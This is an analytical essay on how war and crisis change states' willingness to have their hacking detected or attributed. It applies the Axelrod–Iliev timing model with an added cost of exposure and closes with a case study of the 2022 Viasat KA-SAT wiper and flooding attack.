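# How War and Crisis Change a State's Willingness to Be Caught Hacking

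## What it means for a state to be caught

Governments hack foreign computers to spy, steal and sabotage, and they usually try to avoid being caught. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, tracks how many days pass before an intrusion is discovered, known as dwell time. In the cases it worked on in 2025, the median was 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days for all intrusions (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). Some intruders went undetected for nearly 400 days using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that sits on network equipment that ordinary security software does not watch. The true figures are probably higher, because intrusions that are never discovered aren't counted.

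Some wartime hacking looks very different from this. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the modems' owners were almost certain to notice. The difference may be that more was at stake, that being caught had milder consequences, that the hackers had less time to be careful, or that they simply did worse work. The explanation matters to anyone whose security depends partly on attackers' fear of discovery, because that protection weakens when the fear does.

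AI companies are in this position. A trained AI model consists of its model weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on enough suitable hardware. A state might want them because they would give it a rival's finished model without the time and money that training takes. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes Chinese firms that cut development time and cost even without the weights, by training their own models on the answers of American ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies sit at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, which is enough to stop criminals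 but not skilled hackers working for a government.

### The steps of exposure

A state may mind some ways of being caught far more than others. Exposure covers any step by which a hidden operation becomes known. The mildest step is detection, when the victim notices that an operation is under way or has happened. Attribution is a judgement about who carried it out, and it counts as two steps, private and public, because a victim can reach the judgement without announcing it. Acknowledgement comes when the state responsible publicly says it carried out the operation.

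The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows how a state can accept detection while resisting attribution. The hackers, calling themselves the Guardians of Peace, demanded that the studio not release the film *The Interview*. Their threat depended on Sony knowing that they had its e-mails and financial records, but not on its knowing who they were. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement, and Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, judge that the coercion partly worked anyway. Researchers call an invented group of this kind, which claims a state's operation as its own, a front persona.

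Britain's secret war in Yemen in the 1960s was exposed one step further. According to Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, whose interests there were the target, knew enough about the operation to send the people running it a Christmas card. Britain tolerated Nasser knowing but was not willing to acknowledge the operation in public.

China has tolerated public blame for hacking and conveyed its message privately, without a public admission. American officials have for years blamed it for Volt Typhoon, a campaign of intrusions into US ports, water utilities and airports. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a closed meeting in December 2024 at which a Chinese official linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. According to the Journal's sources, the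 remarks were indirect, and most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* overstates this as a confession.

A state can acknowledge an operation without giving the details. Most governments do not disclose offensive hacking at all, according to Louise Marie Hurel's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. The United States first disclosed such hacking in 2016, when it acknowledged disrupting Islamic State's propaganda network. In 2026 American leaders credited Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, with a part in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The Record called this the most public acknowledgement of Cyber Command's role to date, but the leaders left out most of the specifics.

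The attacker decides whether to acknowledge an attack, but public attribution is mostly up to the victim. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat identifying the attacker and announcing its identity as separate decisions. Kuehn (2023), in a background paper for the think tank ORF America, describes the announcement as a political tool that governments often choose not to use. A victim may prefer silence so that it can back down without losing face, or so that its own public does not demand revenge. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that outsiders then cannot tell whether the victim really doesn't know who attacked it or is only pretending not to. A list of publicly attributed attacks therefore reflects the victims' politics as well as the attackers' behaviour.

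### Clandestine and covert

Pentagon doctrine distinguishes clandestine operations, in which the state hides the act, from covert operations, in which it hides its own role. A covert act may itself be in plain view, as an assassination usually is. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) also gives the narrower legal definition. In US law, covert action means activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

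The legal definition of covert action excludes intelligence collection. It also excludes traditional military activities, which the armed forces carry out as part of a current or expected conflict where the overall American role is public. Even if the military keeps such an activity completely secret, it does not need the written presidential authorisation that covert action requires. For the United States at least, an open war therefore removes one procedural requirement for a secret operation.

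Hacking nearly always starts out clandestine, because a victim who knew of an attack in advance would fix the vulnerability. Poznansky and Perkoski therefore regard secrecy at the planning stage as close to compulsory, and claiming credit as a political choice made afterwards. Spies have little reason to claim credit, since doing so endangers their access and gains them nothing. Sabotage is different because its effects show. A wiper, malicious software that destroys data or makes a device unusable, can be clandestine only until it runs. After that, the attacker can at best stay covert by hiding its own role. A highly visible wiper attack is therefore weak evidence that the attacker stopped trying to hide, since wiper attacks are usually visible anyway.

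### Denials that nobody believes

The textbook standard for covert action is plausible deniability. In 1948 the US National Security Council asked for operations that the government could "plausibly disclaim" if they came to light. Cormac and Aldrich argue that a great many operations never met this standard, including some that people count as successes. They say the textbook confuses whether outsiders can identify the sponsor with whether the sponsor admits its role. They use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where outsiders can identify the sponsor but it won't admit its role. Their most obvious example is the Cold War "secret armies" of up to 40,000 people.

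British planners used more exact terms in private. A 1964 committee distinguished "untraceable" operations, where nobody could prove Britain's involvement and ideally nobody would suspect it, from "deniable" ones. In a deniable operation, Britain's involvement was probable and there was arguable evidence for it, but ministers still thought it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

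Leaders settle for a secret that everyone knows mostly because it lets a government send a message without forcing anyone to answer it. When Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, the warning to Iran worked only if people believed Israel was involved. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria, and because Moscow did not acknowledge them, both governments found it easier to back away. Sometimes a leader wants the suspicion to remain. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was arming Afghan rebels, partly because a denial would have eased the pressure on the Soviet Union. These signals can also fail to get through. British raids during the confrontation with Indonesia deterred less than London had hoped because communications inside the Indonesian army were so poor.

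This may not fully apply to hacking, for two reasons. Historians mostly study operations that became public, so the sample leans towards failed secrecy, and Cormac and Aldrich concede that it may still be missing some well-kept secrets. Their strongest cases are also paramilitary, and an army in the jungle is much harder to hide than a few hackers.

Brown and Fazal (2021) find in *#SorryNotSorry* that governments blamed for hacking typically refuse to comment, or issue a statement that sounds like a denial without being one. They argue that this lets the accused state avoid an open admission, which might oblige the victim to retaliate, while remaining a suspect, so that rivals keep wondering how capable and determined it is. An ally's silence can also leave rivals unsure what the alliance can do. A government that denied every operation it had not carried out would make each later "no comment"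 look like an admission.

Other states deny accusations outright. China denied breaking into the US government's personnel office, where hackers stole the records of millions of federal employees, and Russia denied interfering in the 2016 American election. A state's refusal to deny an accusation at least suggests that it can tolerate being suspected, even if it could not tolerate proof of its involvement.

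### Loud and quiet tools

In 2016 Shawn Turskey, the executive director of US Cyber Command, told a conference that the command sometimes wanted the other side to know who was responsible. It was looking for "loud" tools, which a victim could trace definitively to the US military. According to CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command director*, he contrasted this with the intelligence agencies, where "you never want to be caught" and the habit is to work stealthily and slowly. He said Cyber Command needed tools and infrastructure entirely separate from theirs.

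The security scholar Herb Lin doubted the stated reason, because Washington could claim credit for an attack by telephoning the other government and mentioning a detail that only the attacker would know. *Still More on Loud Cyber Weapons* (2016) gives his alternative explanation. A hacking tool has one part that gains access and another, the payload, that carries out the task. Spies and saboteurs can gain access in the same way, but sabotage alerts the victim, who investigates and may find remnants of the tool and use them to search for anything similar. If the spies' tools share the same code or methods, one act of sabotage can expose years of quiet collection. So the military needs separate tools whether or not it wants to be recognised, and an attacker would be happy if the victim never noticed.

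Lin's argument explains the separate toolkit well, but it does less to explain why anyone would want a tool that is traceable on purpose. Poznansky and Perkoski supply a motive. A threat of future hacking is hard to believe because describing the attack in advance would ruin it, but a state can show that the threat is real by taking credit for a past attack. Cyber Command could have had both motives. Seeing two sets of tools is not enough for an outsider to infer that their owner wants to be identified.

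### What exposure can cost

The price of being caught depends on which step the operation has reached.

- Lost access. Once victims know they have an intruder, they can shut it out, and the state loses whatever it would have learned or been able to sabotage later. Hurel makes this point about Venezuela: access to its networks might have been worth more for watching the country after the raid than for switching off the lights during it.
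- Burned tools. To burn a tool, an access or an agent is to use it in a way that is expected to lose it. Defenders who recover a tool can look for it in other places, so the damage may spread well beyond one victim.
- Expelled or arrested people. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, after catching them in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the chemical weapons watchdog there. Officers whom a government has publicly identified are of little use abroad afterwards.
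- Sanctions and diplomatic penalties. Kuehn notes that a government needs high confidence in its attribution before it can hold an attacker to account in this way.
- Retaliation, by hacking or by other means. States have more to fear here than hacker groups do, because everyone knows where to find them.

Detection alone is enough for a state to lose its access and the use of its tools, even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Expulsions, sanctions and retaliation depend on attribution, and governments usually have to accuse the state publicly before they can impose the heavier penalties. Acknowledging the operation can make the consequences worse, because the victim can no longer pretend not to know. A state that uses a front persona may accept losing its access and tools but still hope to avoid the other consequences.

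### Tolerance for exposure

A state's tolerance for exposure is the largest expected loss from being caught that it will accept for a given gain. Expected loss is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. Suppose a government values an operation at 10 and would accept an expected loss of up to 5 to carry it out. If exposure would bring a loss of 20, the government will go ahead only when the chance of exposure is 25% or less. If a war has already brought on the sanctions and expulsions, so that exposure would add a loss of only 5, the government will go ahead even if exposure is certain. Its hacking will then be much noisier even though its tolerance has not changed.

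Higher stakes can also produce the same noise, because a bigger gain justifies a bigger loss. The stakes threshold is the lowest level of stakes at which using a tool or an access is worth the risk of losing it and being caught. For some choices, this threshold can be calculated.

Causes other than a tolerance for being caught leave much the same traces. Careless hackers skip easy precautions because nobody has weighed the risk. Unskilled hackers want to hide but can't. A state that is signalling wants the victim to know, so exposure is a benefit and has little to do with its tolerance. The fact that investigators caught an operation is consistent with all of these causes. If the same unit hid its work better elsewhere in the same months, poor skill is a less likely explanation. It also helps to know whether the operation could have been hidden at all, given its purpose. A signature or a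 private message to the victim points to signalling.

When more of a state's operations come to light from one year to the next, part of the reason may be that its victims have started looking harder. In 2025 the organisations in Mandiant's cases found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% the year before, according to Kutscher. The median time that intruders went undetected across all cases still rose from 11 days to 14, which Mandiant attributes to attackers getting better at evasion.

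## How high stakes must be before exposure is worth it

Some of the most valuable hacking tools exploit a flaw that the victim doesn't know about. The victim may notice and fix the flaw if the attacker uses the tool, but may also fix it while the attacker waits, which wastes the tool. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a mathematical model of this choice that can be used to calculate how high the stakes must be to justify using the tool. The model has no separate term for sanctions, retaliation and the other consequences of being caught, but adding one takes a single step.

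### Using a tool or saving it

In the model, an attacker owns one tool and time passes in periods, such as years. Each year the attacker learns the current stakes, s, meaning how much it would gain by using the tool now. It knows how common high and low stakes are, but not when the high ones will come. Its decision depends on four other quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the tool still works next year if the attacker uses it now.
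- Persistence, P, is the probability that the tool still works next year if the attacker does not use it now.
- The discount factor, w, is how much a gain next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the attacker uses the tool. The attacker chooses T.

A "tool" here is anything that gets an attacker into a particular target, including an insider or a trick played on an employee. S and P depend on the victim as well as the tool, since the same tool lasts longer against an organisation that is slow to fix its software.

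Let V be the value of owning the tool. If the stakes reach the threshold, the attacker uses the tool. It gains G(T), the average stakes at or above T, and keeps a tool that survives with probability S. If the stakes fall short, it gains nothing this year and keeps a tool that survives with probability P. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they happen gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

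Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

The best threshold maximizes V. With a low threshold, the attacker uses the tool often, but for small gains and at the risk of not having it when a large gain is possible.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a die. Suppose P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, so using the tool halves its chance of surviving the year. If the attacker uses the tool whenever the stakes are at least 3, it does so in two years out of three, and the stakes in those years average 4.5. V is then 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77.

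| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average stakes when used | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3, though 2 is nearly as good. Using the tool now is worth s + wSV and saving it is worth wPV, so the attacker should use it whenever s is at least w(P − S)V. That quantity is the future gain the attacker should expect to give up by using the tool today. Here it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or 2.08, so a roll of 2 is slightly too low.

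Low persistence favours early use because a tool that probably won't work next year is hardly worth saving. When Axelrod and Iliev set stealth (S) at half of persistence (P), the best threshold is 1 for any P up to 0.4, which means using the tool at once whatever the stakes. The threshold rises to 3 when P is 0.8 and to 4 when an unused tool is certain to last.

High stealth also lowers the threshold, because using the tool barely shortens its life. With P at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when S is 0.4 but only 1 when S is 0.7. This is one way to explain why states spy constantly in peacetime. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the Chinese army used its tools on American companies when little was at stake because it expected either that the tools would not last long or that some victims would be slow to detect them. A tool that gives itself away when used, as a wiper does, has low stealth and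 is worth saving if it would otherwise last.

The threshold also depends on how unequal the stakes are. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the same P and S, the best threshold is 8, so the attacker uses the tool in half of all years instead of two thirds. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics is more like this second die, because a few events matter far more than the rest. They warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by quiet years, since a rival may be saving its best tools.

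### Do hacking tools still last?

Axelrod and Iliev thought in 2014 that persistence could be very high. They cited a study of the Chrome and Firefox browsers in which other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of flaws over three years. They predicted that if more people looked for flaws, persistence would fall and states would use their tools sooner and at lower stakes.

AI has since made finding software flaws much easier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that those firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the cryptographer Matthew Green's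 argument that such searches could leave governments with fewer flaws to exploit. Stealth may be falling too. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public fix was available. A victim that knows only roughly how an intruder got in may now be able to find the flaw quickly.

It is less clear that the tools states already own have lost much of their value. Mosk found that the number of flaws attackers exploited did not change, which fits the idea that defenders were mostly finding flaws attackers had not found. Outsiders can't see which flaws governments have stockpiled. A flaw is also far from being a working tool. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that buyers pay for something that works reliably against a hardened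 target without being noticed. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5–7 million for a way into an iPhone, and prices had been rising as vendors improved their products.

My reading would be that persistence is falling for tools aimed at well-defended software, by an amount that nobody has measured.

 A general fall would lower thresholds in peacetime as well as in war, so it would make the two look more alike.

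### Adding the price of being caught

Axelrod and Iliev count every consequence of an attack as part of its gain. They say the gain should include political effects and will depend on whether the two sides are already fighting. The extension below separates out the harm to the attacker from exposure, which makes it easier to see what a war changes. Neither the extension nor its numbers come from Axelrod and Iliev.

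Let c be the expected cost of exposure, from expulsions, sanctions and retaliation, each time the attacker uses the tool. It leaves out the loss of the tool itself, which stealth already covers. The attacker should then use the tool when:

s ≥ c + w(P − S)V

Here c is the loss from being caught and w(P − S)V is the value of keeping the tool. V is now calculated from gains minus c. If c is 2 and the die is the same, rolls of 4, 5 and 6 bring net gains of 2, 3 and 4. V is largest with a threshold of 4, where it equals 1.5 / 0.46, or 3.26. The value of keeping the tool is then 1.17, so the stakes have to reach 2 + 1.17, or 3.17, and the lowest roll that does so is 4.

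| Situation | P | S | c | Value of keeping the tool | Stakes needed | Lowest roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.17 | 3.17 | 4 |
| Exposure costs nothing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Tool will not last | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.27 | 2.27 | 3 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Exposure costs more | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.45 | 4.45 | 5 |

Cutting the penalty for exposure, c, from 2 to 0 lowers the stakes needed to justify using a tool by only about 1.1. The attacker avoids a loss of 2 each time it uses the tool, but this also makes the tool more valuable to keep. A state with nothing to fear from exposure should therefore still hide its work if its tools would last. If its tools won't last either, it also has less reason to save them, so it uses them at any stakes.

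These figures assume that the change is permanent. If a war instead cuts c to 0 for this year only, and the attacker expects c to return to 2 afterwards, the value of keeping the tool stays at 1.17. A roll of 2 is then enough to justify using it, compared with 3 if the change were permanent. A state therefore has more reason to use its tools now if it expects its immunity to end.

The same applies to a temporary scare. If c rises to 4 permanently, the attacker acts on a roll of 5 or higher. If c rises to 4 for only one year, the stakes must reach 5.17, so the attacker acts only on a 6.

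In real operations, keeping hidden access in a foreign network already risks exposure, so c should count only the extra loss from using the access rather than just holding it. The value of c can also be negative if a state wants the victim to know who attacked it.

### When an accusation does not hurt

The size of c depends partly on whether the victim can harm the attacker by naming it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this as a "blame game", in which one player decides whether to attack and the other then decides whether to blame it publicly.

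The attacker is either "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" to blame. A state may be vulnerable because its diplomatic position is weak and publicity would hurt it, or because the victim could hit back. It may be invulnerable because nobody can trace the attack convincingly, or because the victim has no suitable response. A "knowledgeable" victim can tell which kind of attacker it faces.

A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker, because it gains by doing so. It blames an attacker it cannot hurt only if silence would cost more than a futile accusation. A victim that doesn't know has to estimate the probability that the attacker is vulnerable. It should accuse if that probability is above the following:

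(cost of a futile accusation − cost of silence) / (cost of a futile accusation + gain from a successful one)

Suppose a victim loses 6 by accusing the wrong state, loses 1 by staying silent and gains 4 by accusing the right one. It should accuse when it is more than 50% sure who hacked it. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 4, it should accuse when it is more than 20% sure.

In this model, an attacker that is not vulnerable always attacks. A vulnerable attacker that expects the victim to accuse it attacks only if the gain is larger than the loss from blame. If the victim is too unsure to accuse on suspicion alone, a vulnerable attacker attacks if the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is less than the gain divided by the loss. For a gain of 5 and a loss of 20, that threshold is 25%.

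In the model, peace is possible only when the attacker is vulnerable. Edwards and colleagues conclude that getting better at tracing attacks does little to deter an attacker that is not vulnerable. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Axelrod on "the blame game" for measuring cyber attack response* (2017) quotes Axelrod, one of the model's designers, on such an attacker: "It may not matter whether they're blamed or not."

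Victims sometimes publicly accuse attackers even when they doubt that exposure will hurt them. In 2016 the United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama said he doubted that public shaming would work on Russia. Edwards and colleagues attribute the accusation to mounting public pressure, which made it harder to stay silent. A public accusation is therefore poor evidence that the accuser expects it to hurt the attacker.

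The model takes an attacker's vulnerability as given, but a war could change it. A government that its enemies have already sanctioned and isolated may be close to "not vulnerable" to them but still vulnerable to a neutral country whose trade it needs. So c may fall for some victims and not others.

The blame game also does not account for the value of the attacker's tool. It implies that an attacker with nothing to fear from blame (c = 0) should always attack, but in the die example that attacker still waits for a roll of 3. The attacker has a reason to avoid detection even when it no longer has a reason to avoid attribution.

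### How war changes the calculation

War can change the decision through five channels: higher stakes, sanctions already imposed, access that may soon vanish, deadlines, and greater danger of retaliation.

Higher stakes raise s, so an attacker that would not act on a 2 in peacetime acts on a 6 in war, even though its threshold is the same. Expecting higher stakes later makes an attacker less willing to act now, because the tool becomes more valuable to keep. Suppose the attacker with c at 0 knew that next year's stakes would be 20. The tool would then be worth about 22 next year, and the value of keeping it would be 7.95, more than any roll of the die. A state that is planning a war may therefore be unusually careful with its best tools until the war starts.

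Sanctions that are already in force lower c, since a government can't impose the same penalty twice. How much they lower it depends on what penalties remain, so a state under light sanctions still has a lot to lose.

War can also lower persistence by ending a state's access to the systems it has hacked. Victims change passwords, disconnect systems or move them abroad, and bombs destroy the buildings that house them. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the short life of hacking tools may force "use-or-lose choices" once a state expects a conflict. If a tool will be useless tomorrow whether or not the attacker uses it, keeping it has no value, and the attacker should use it whenever s is at least c.

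A more alert victim can also make an attacker more careful. If the victim gets better at spotting intruders but no faster at fixing unknown flaws, stealth (S) falls while persistence (P) does not. With c at 0 and P at 0.8, cutting S from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the stakes needed from 2.08 to 2.70.

A deadline works much like low persistence. Disrupting an army's communications is worth most in the hours when the attack begins, and a tool built for it is worth little afterwards. Deadlines also leave less time to hide the work, which makes exposure more likely and raises c. An attacker may accept this rather than miss the date. Axelrod and Iliev see signs of haste in Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations, but its code had mistakes, and the company finished cleaning up within four days.

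The risk of retaliation is what makes states more careful. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, lists fear of retaliation and tacit bargaining between rivals among the reasons states have limited their hacking. Healey and Jervis expect victims to feel less restraint during an acute crisis and perhaps to answer with force, which would raise c. They still expect states to take more risks overall, because states will care less about losing their tools and may see an advantage in striking first.

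The model alone doesn't show which effect is stronger. Fear of retaliation probably matters most while both sides still hope to avoid a war, and less once they are fighting.

### Objections to the model

Nobody can measure the model's inputs. Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist, wrote on a University of Kent blog that users must guess some probabilities and measure some "unmeasurables", and that the case studies never assign values to the variables. Paulson and Griffin add in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the model defines stakes too vaguely to be useful, because every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political climate.

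This weakens the case studies more than the model. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and went undetected for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev judge that it had low persistence, good stealth and high stakes, so its owners should have used it as soon as possible, and apparently they did. Rathi (2014), in *New cyber-attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, reports that the security expert Alan Woodward thinks the model fits past cases well. But each of those three conditions favours early use, and Axelrod and Iliev estimated them after the fact, so it would have been hard for the case not to fit.

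Boiten also told Rathi that the model ignores Stuxnet's reliance on four flaws, since the attack would have failed if Iran had fixed even one. The model can account for this through persistence. If each flaw had a 90% chance of lasting the year, independently of the others, the chance of all four lasting would be about 66%.

Another problem is that the model draws each year's stakes independently, so a crisis this month doesn't make one next month more likely. Axelrod and Iliev concede that this assumption may not hold over very short intervals, which are the ones that matter in a war. The rule can still hold if V is the value of the tool given what the attacker now expects, as in the example with stakes of 20, but the specific thresholds do not.

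Paulson and Griffin drop the threshold and instead solve directly for when to attack. In their model, the attacker's gains change over time, and there is an explicit loss once the victim discovers the tool. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the attacker should attack immediately or never, depending on whether the total payoff is positive. This agrees with Axelrod and Iliev, who also find no reason to wait when the stakes never change.

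They then ran 10,000 simulations of ten periods each, with the gains drifting up and down at random. The best time to attack was usually the last period when the gains moved in small steps, and usually near the start when the steps were ten times larger. But in their Stuxnet example, larger steps made it less clear that immediate use was best. They also found the best moment in each run by looking back over the whole run, which a real attacker cannot do. Their results are a good reason to take changing stakes seriously, but they don't give a dependable rule about uncertainty.

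The model also assumes a single attacker who weighs every gain and loss. In practice, the agency that uses a tool may not be the one that suffers when it is lost. A military unit that carries out sabotage using a flaw its country's spies also rely on may count the sabotage as a gain and ignore the intelligence lost when the flaw is exposed. That unit undervalues keeping the tool, so it will act at lower stakes than the state as a whole should want.

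States also misjudge whether the stakes are high enough. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, while Japan was holding a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but other countries then invested in their own production, and China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes.

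The directions of the effects are more reliable than the numbers. A state is more careful when being caught would do it more harm and when its tools are worth keeping. Investigators can look for signs of each motive. A state that no longer fears blame but has tools that would still last should stop caring about attribution but still avoid detection wherever it wants to keep its access. A state that still fears blame but has tools that are about to become useless should use them even if that exposes them, but keep hiding its identity. A state that is noisy even where its access would have lasted and exposure would still harm it is more likely to be rushed or careless. Russian hacking in Ukraine offers a chance to compare these patterns because the same units worked there before and during a war.

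## The Viasat attack of 24 February 2022

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. In 2022 it belonged to the American company Viasat, but Skylogic, an Italian subsidiary of the previous owner, Eutelsat, still ran the ground equipment. *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (Gulf Today, 2022) carries a Reuters account of government contracts under which KA-SAT connected Ukrainian military and police units to the internet. The hackers who attacked the network on the morning of the invasion disabled customers' modems and left the satellite alone.

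### The night of the attack

Viasat gave its fullest account at security conferences in 2023. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, hackers tried to log in to a control centre in Turin through the administrators' remote-access system (VPN) at about 5 p.m. on 23 February. Several attempts failed before one worked. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports that the attempts began at about 6 p.m. and that the hackers took hours to find a working login.

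*Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments* (Slowik, 2024) gives the most careful reconstruction of the attack. Around midnight the hackers reached the servers that managed the network. Some of these servers held information about the modems, such as how many were online, and one server could send files to the modems.

At 02:50 UTC (04:50 in Kyiv), President Putin announced a "special military operation". At about 03:02, a flood of malicious traffic began from modems inside Ukraine or equipment attached to them. Viasat's first public report, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), said the flood made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Staff forced the offending modems offline, but others took over. Over about 45 minutes from about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network and did not try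 to reconnect.

The flooding lasted for weeks. In one five-minute period, Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests, and modems that had lost their connection could not reconnect. When Viasat blocked one method, the attackers started forcing particular modems offline.

British and EU officials say the attack came an hour before the invasion, apparently counting from when Russian troops crossed the border rather than from Putin's speech.

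### How the accounts fit together

In its first report, on 30 March 2022, Viasat said that the attackers had used "legitimate, targeted management commands" to overwrite the modems' memory, and that it had found no tampering with the modems' software. In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022), of the security firm SentinelOne, doubted that ordinary commands could do this much damage. They had found a program that someone in Italy had uploaded to a public malware database on 15 March. It overwrites everything it can reach in a modem's storage and then restarts the modem, which no longer works. They named this wiper AcidRain and suggested that the attackers had sent it out through KA-SAT's own management system.

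Viasat then confirmed that the attackers had used AcidRain, and said this was consistent with its report. The command was legitimate in that the network's operators could have issued it themselves, but it ran a wiper. *Space attacks and cyberattacks in Ukraine*, a chapter by Raju and Saalman in a peace research yearbook, nevertheless treats the legitimate command and the wiper as competing explanations. In Reversemode's *VIASAT incident*, the independent researcher Ruben Santamarta reports that he opened an attacked modem and found its memory overwritten, as Viasat had said.

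Some researchers also doubted that the flooding had happened. In late 2022 Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told the journalist Andrea Valentino that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for it, because a wiped modem cannot send anything. But the flooding started more than an hour before the mass loss of modems, so it could have come from modems that still worked. Viasat's 2023 talks described the flooding in enough detail that Falco's objection is hard to sustain.

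How the attackers got a working login is still unknown. Viasat first blamed a "misconfiguration" in the VPN. In 2023 its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said the attackers had used neither a previously unknown flaw nor a default password, and that the company had considered whether an insider helped them.

### One team or two

CyberScoop's headline calls the attack coordinated, and Santamarta suggested in 2022 that the flooding was meant to distract engineers from the wiper. Slowik disagrees, arguing that at least two teams took part and that they do not appear to have worked together.

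The team that used the wiper came in through the company's management network and struck once. The team behind the flooding worked from customers' equipment, started before anyone had broken into the Turin centre and continued for weeks. It also aimed some of its traffic at particular modems, so it already knew a good deal about the network. Slowik thinks the few hours after the Turin login were too short for the attackers to have learned this there.

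The order of events gives some further support to his view, because the flooding probably hindered the wiper. The flooding alerted Viasat's staff more than an hour before most of the modems failed, and modems it had forced offline could not receive the wiper until they reconnected. But the flooding later hampered Viasat's efforts to get customers back online, which a joint plan might have intended.

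Slowik allows that both teams may have reported to the same commanders. He attributes the wiper to Sandworm, the GRU's Unit 74455, because the wiper's code resembles earlier Sandworm tools and Ukraine's computer emergency team has linked a later version of it to the group. He has no comparable evidence about who ran the flooding.

If two teams were involved, the attack was noisier than necessary partly because nobody coordinated them. We can infer little from that part of the noise about how much exposure Russia was willing to accept.

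### The damage

The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Colaluca later said the attack had disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

Viasat said that a factory reset would fully restore the modems, but customers could not do this at home. Rob Joyce, then the cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Reuters that the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out".

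The best-known damage outside Ukraine was to wind power, where about 5,800 turbines made by the German company Enercon lost remote monitoring and control. Most reports place them in Germany, though Slowik notes that some may have been elsewhere in central Europe. The turbines, which had a combined capacity of about 11 gigawatts, kept running automatically, and Germany's information security office found no effect on the grid. According to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a cyber defence centre in Estonia, the turbine outage lasted several weeks. The entry also lists affected internet users in Poland, Germany, Britain, France and the Czech Republic. Raju and Saalman add that the attack disrupted emergency services in France.

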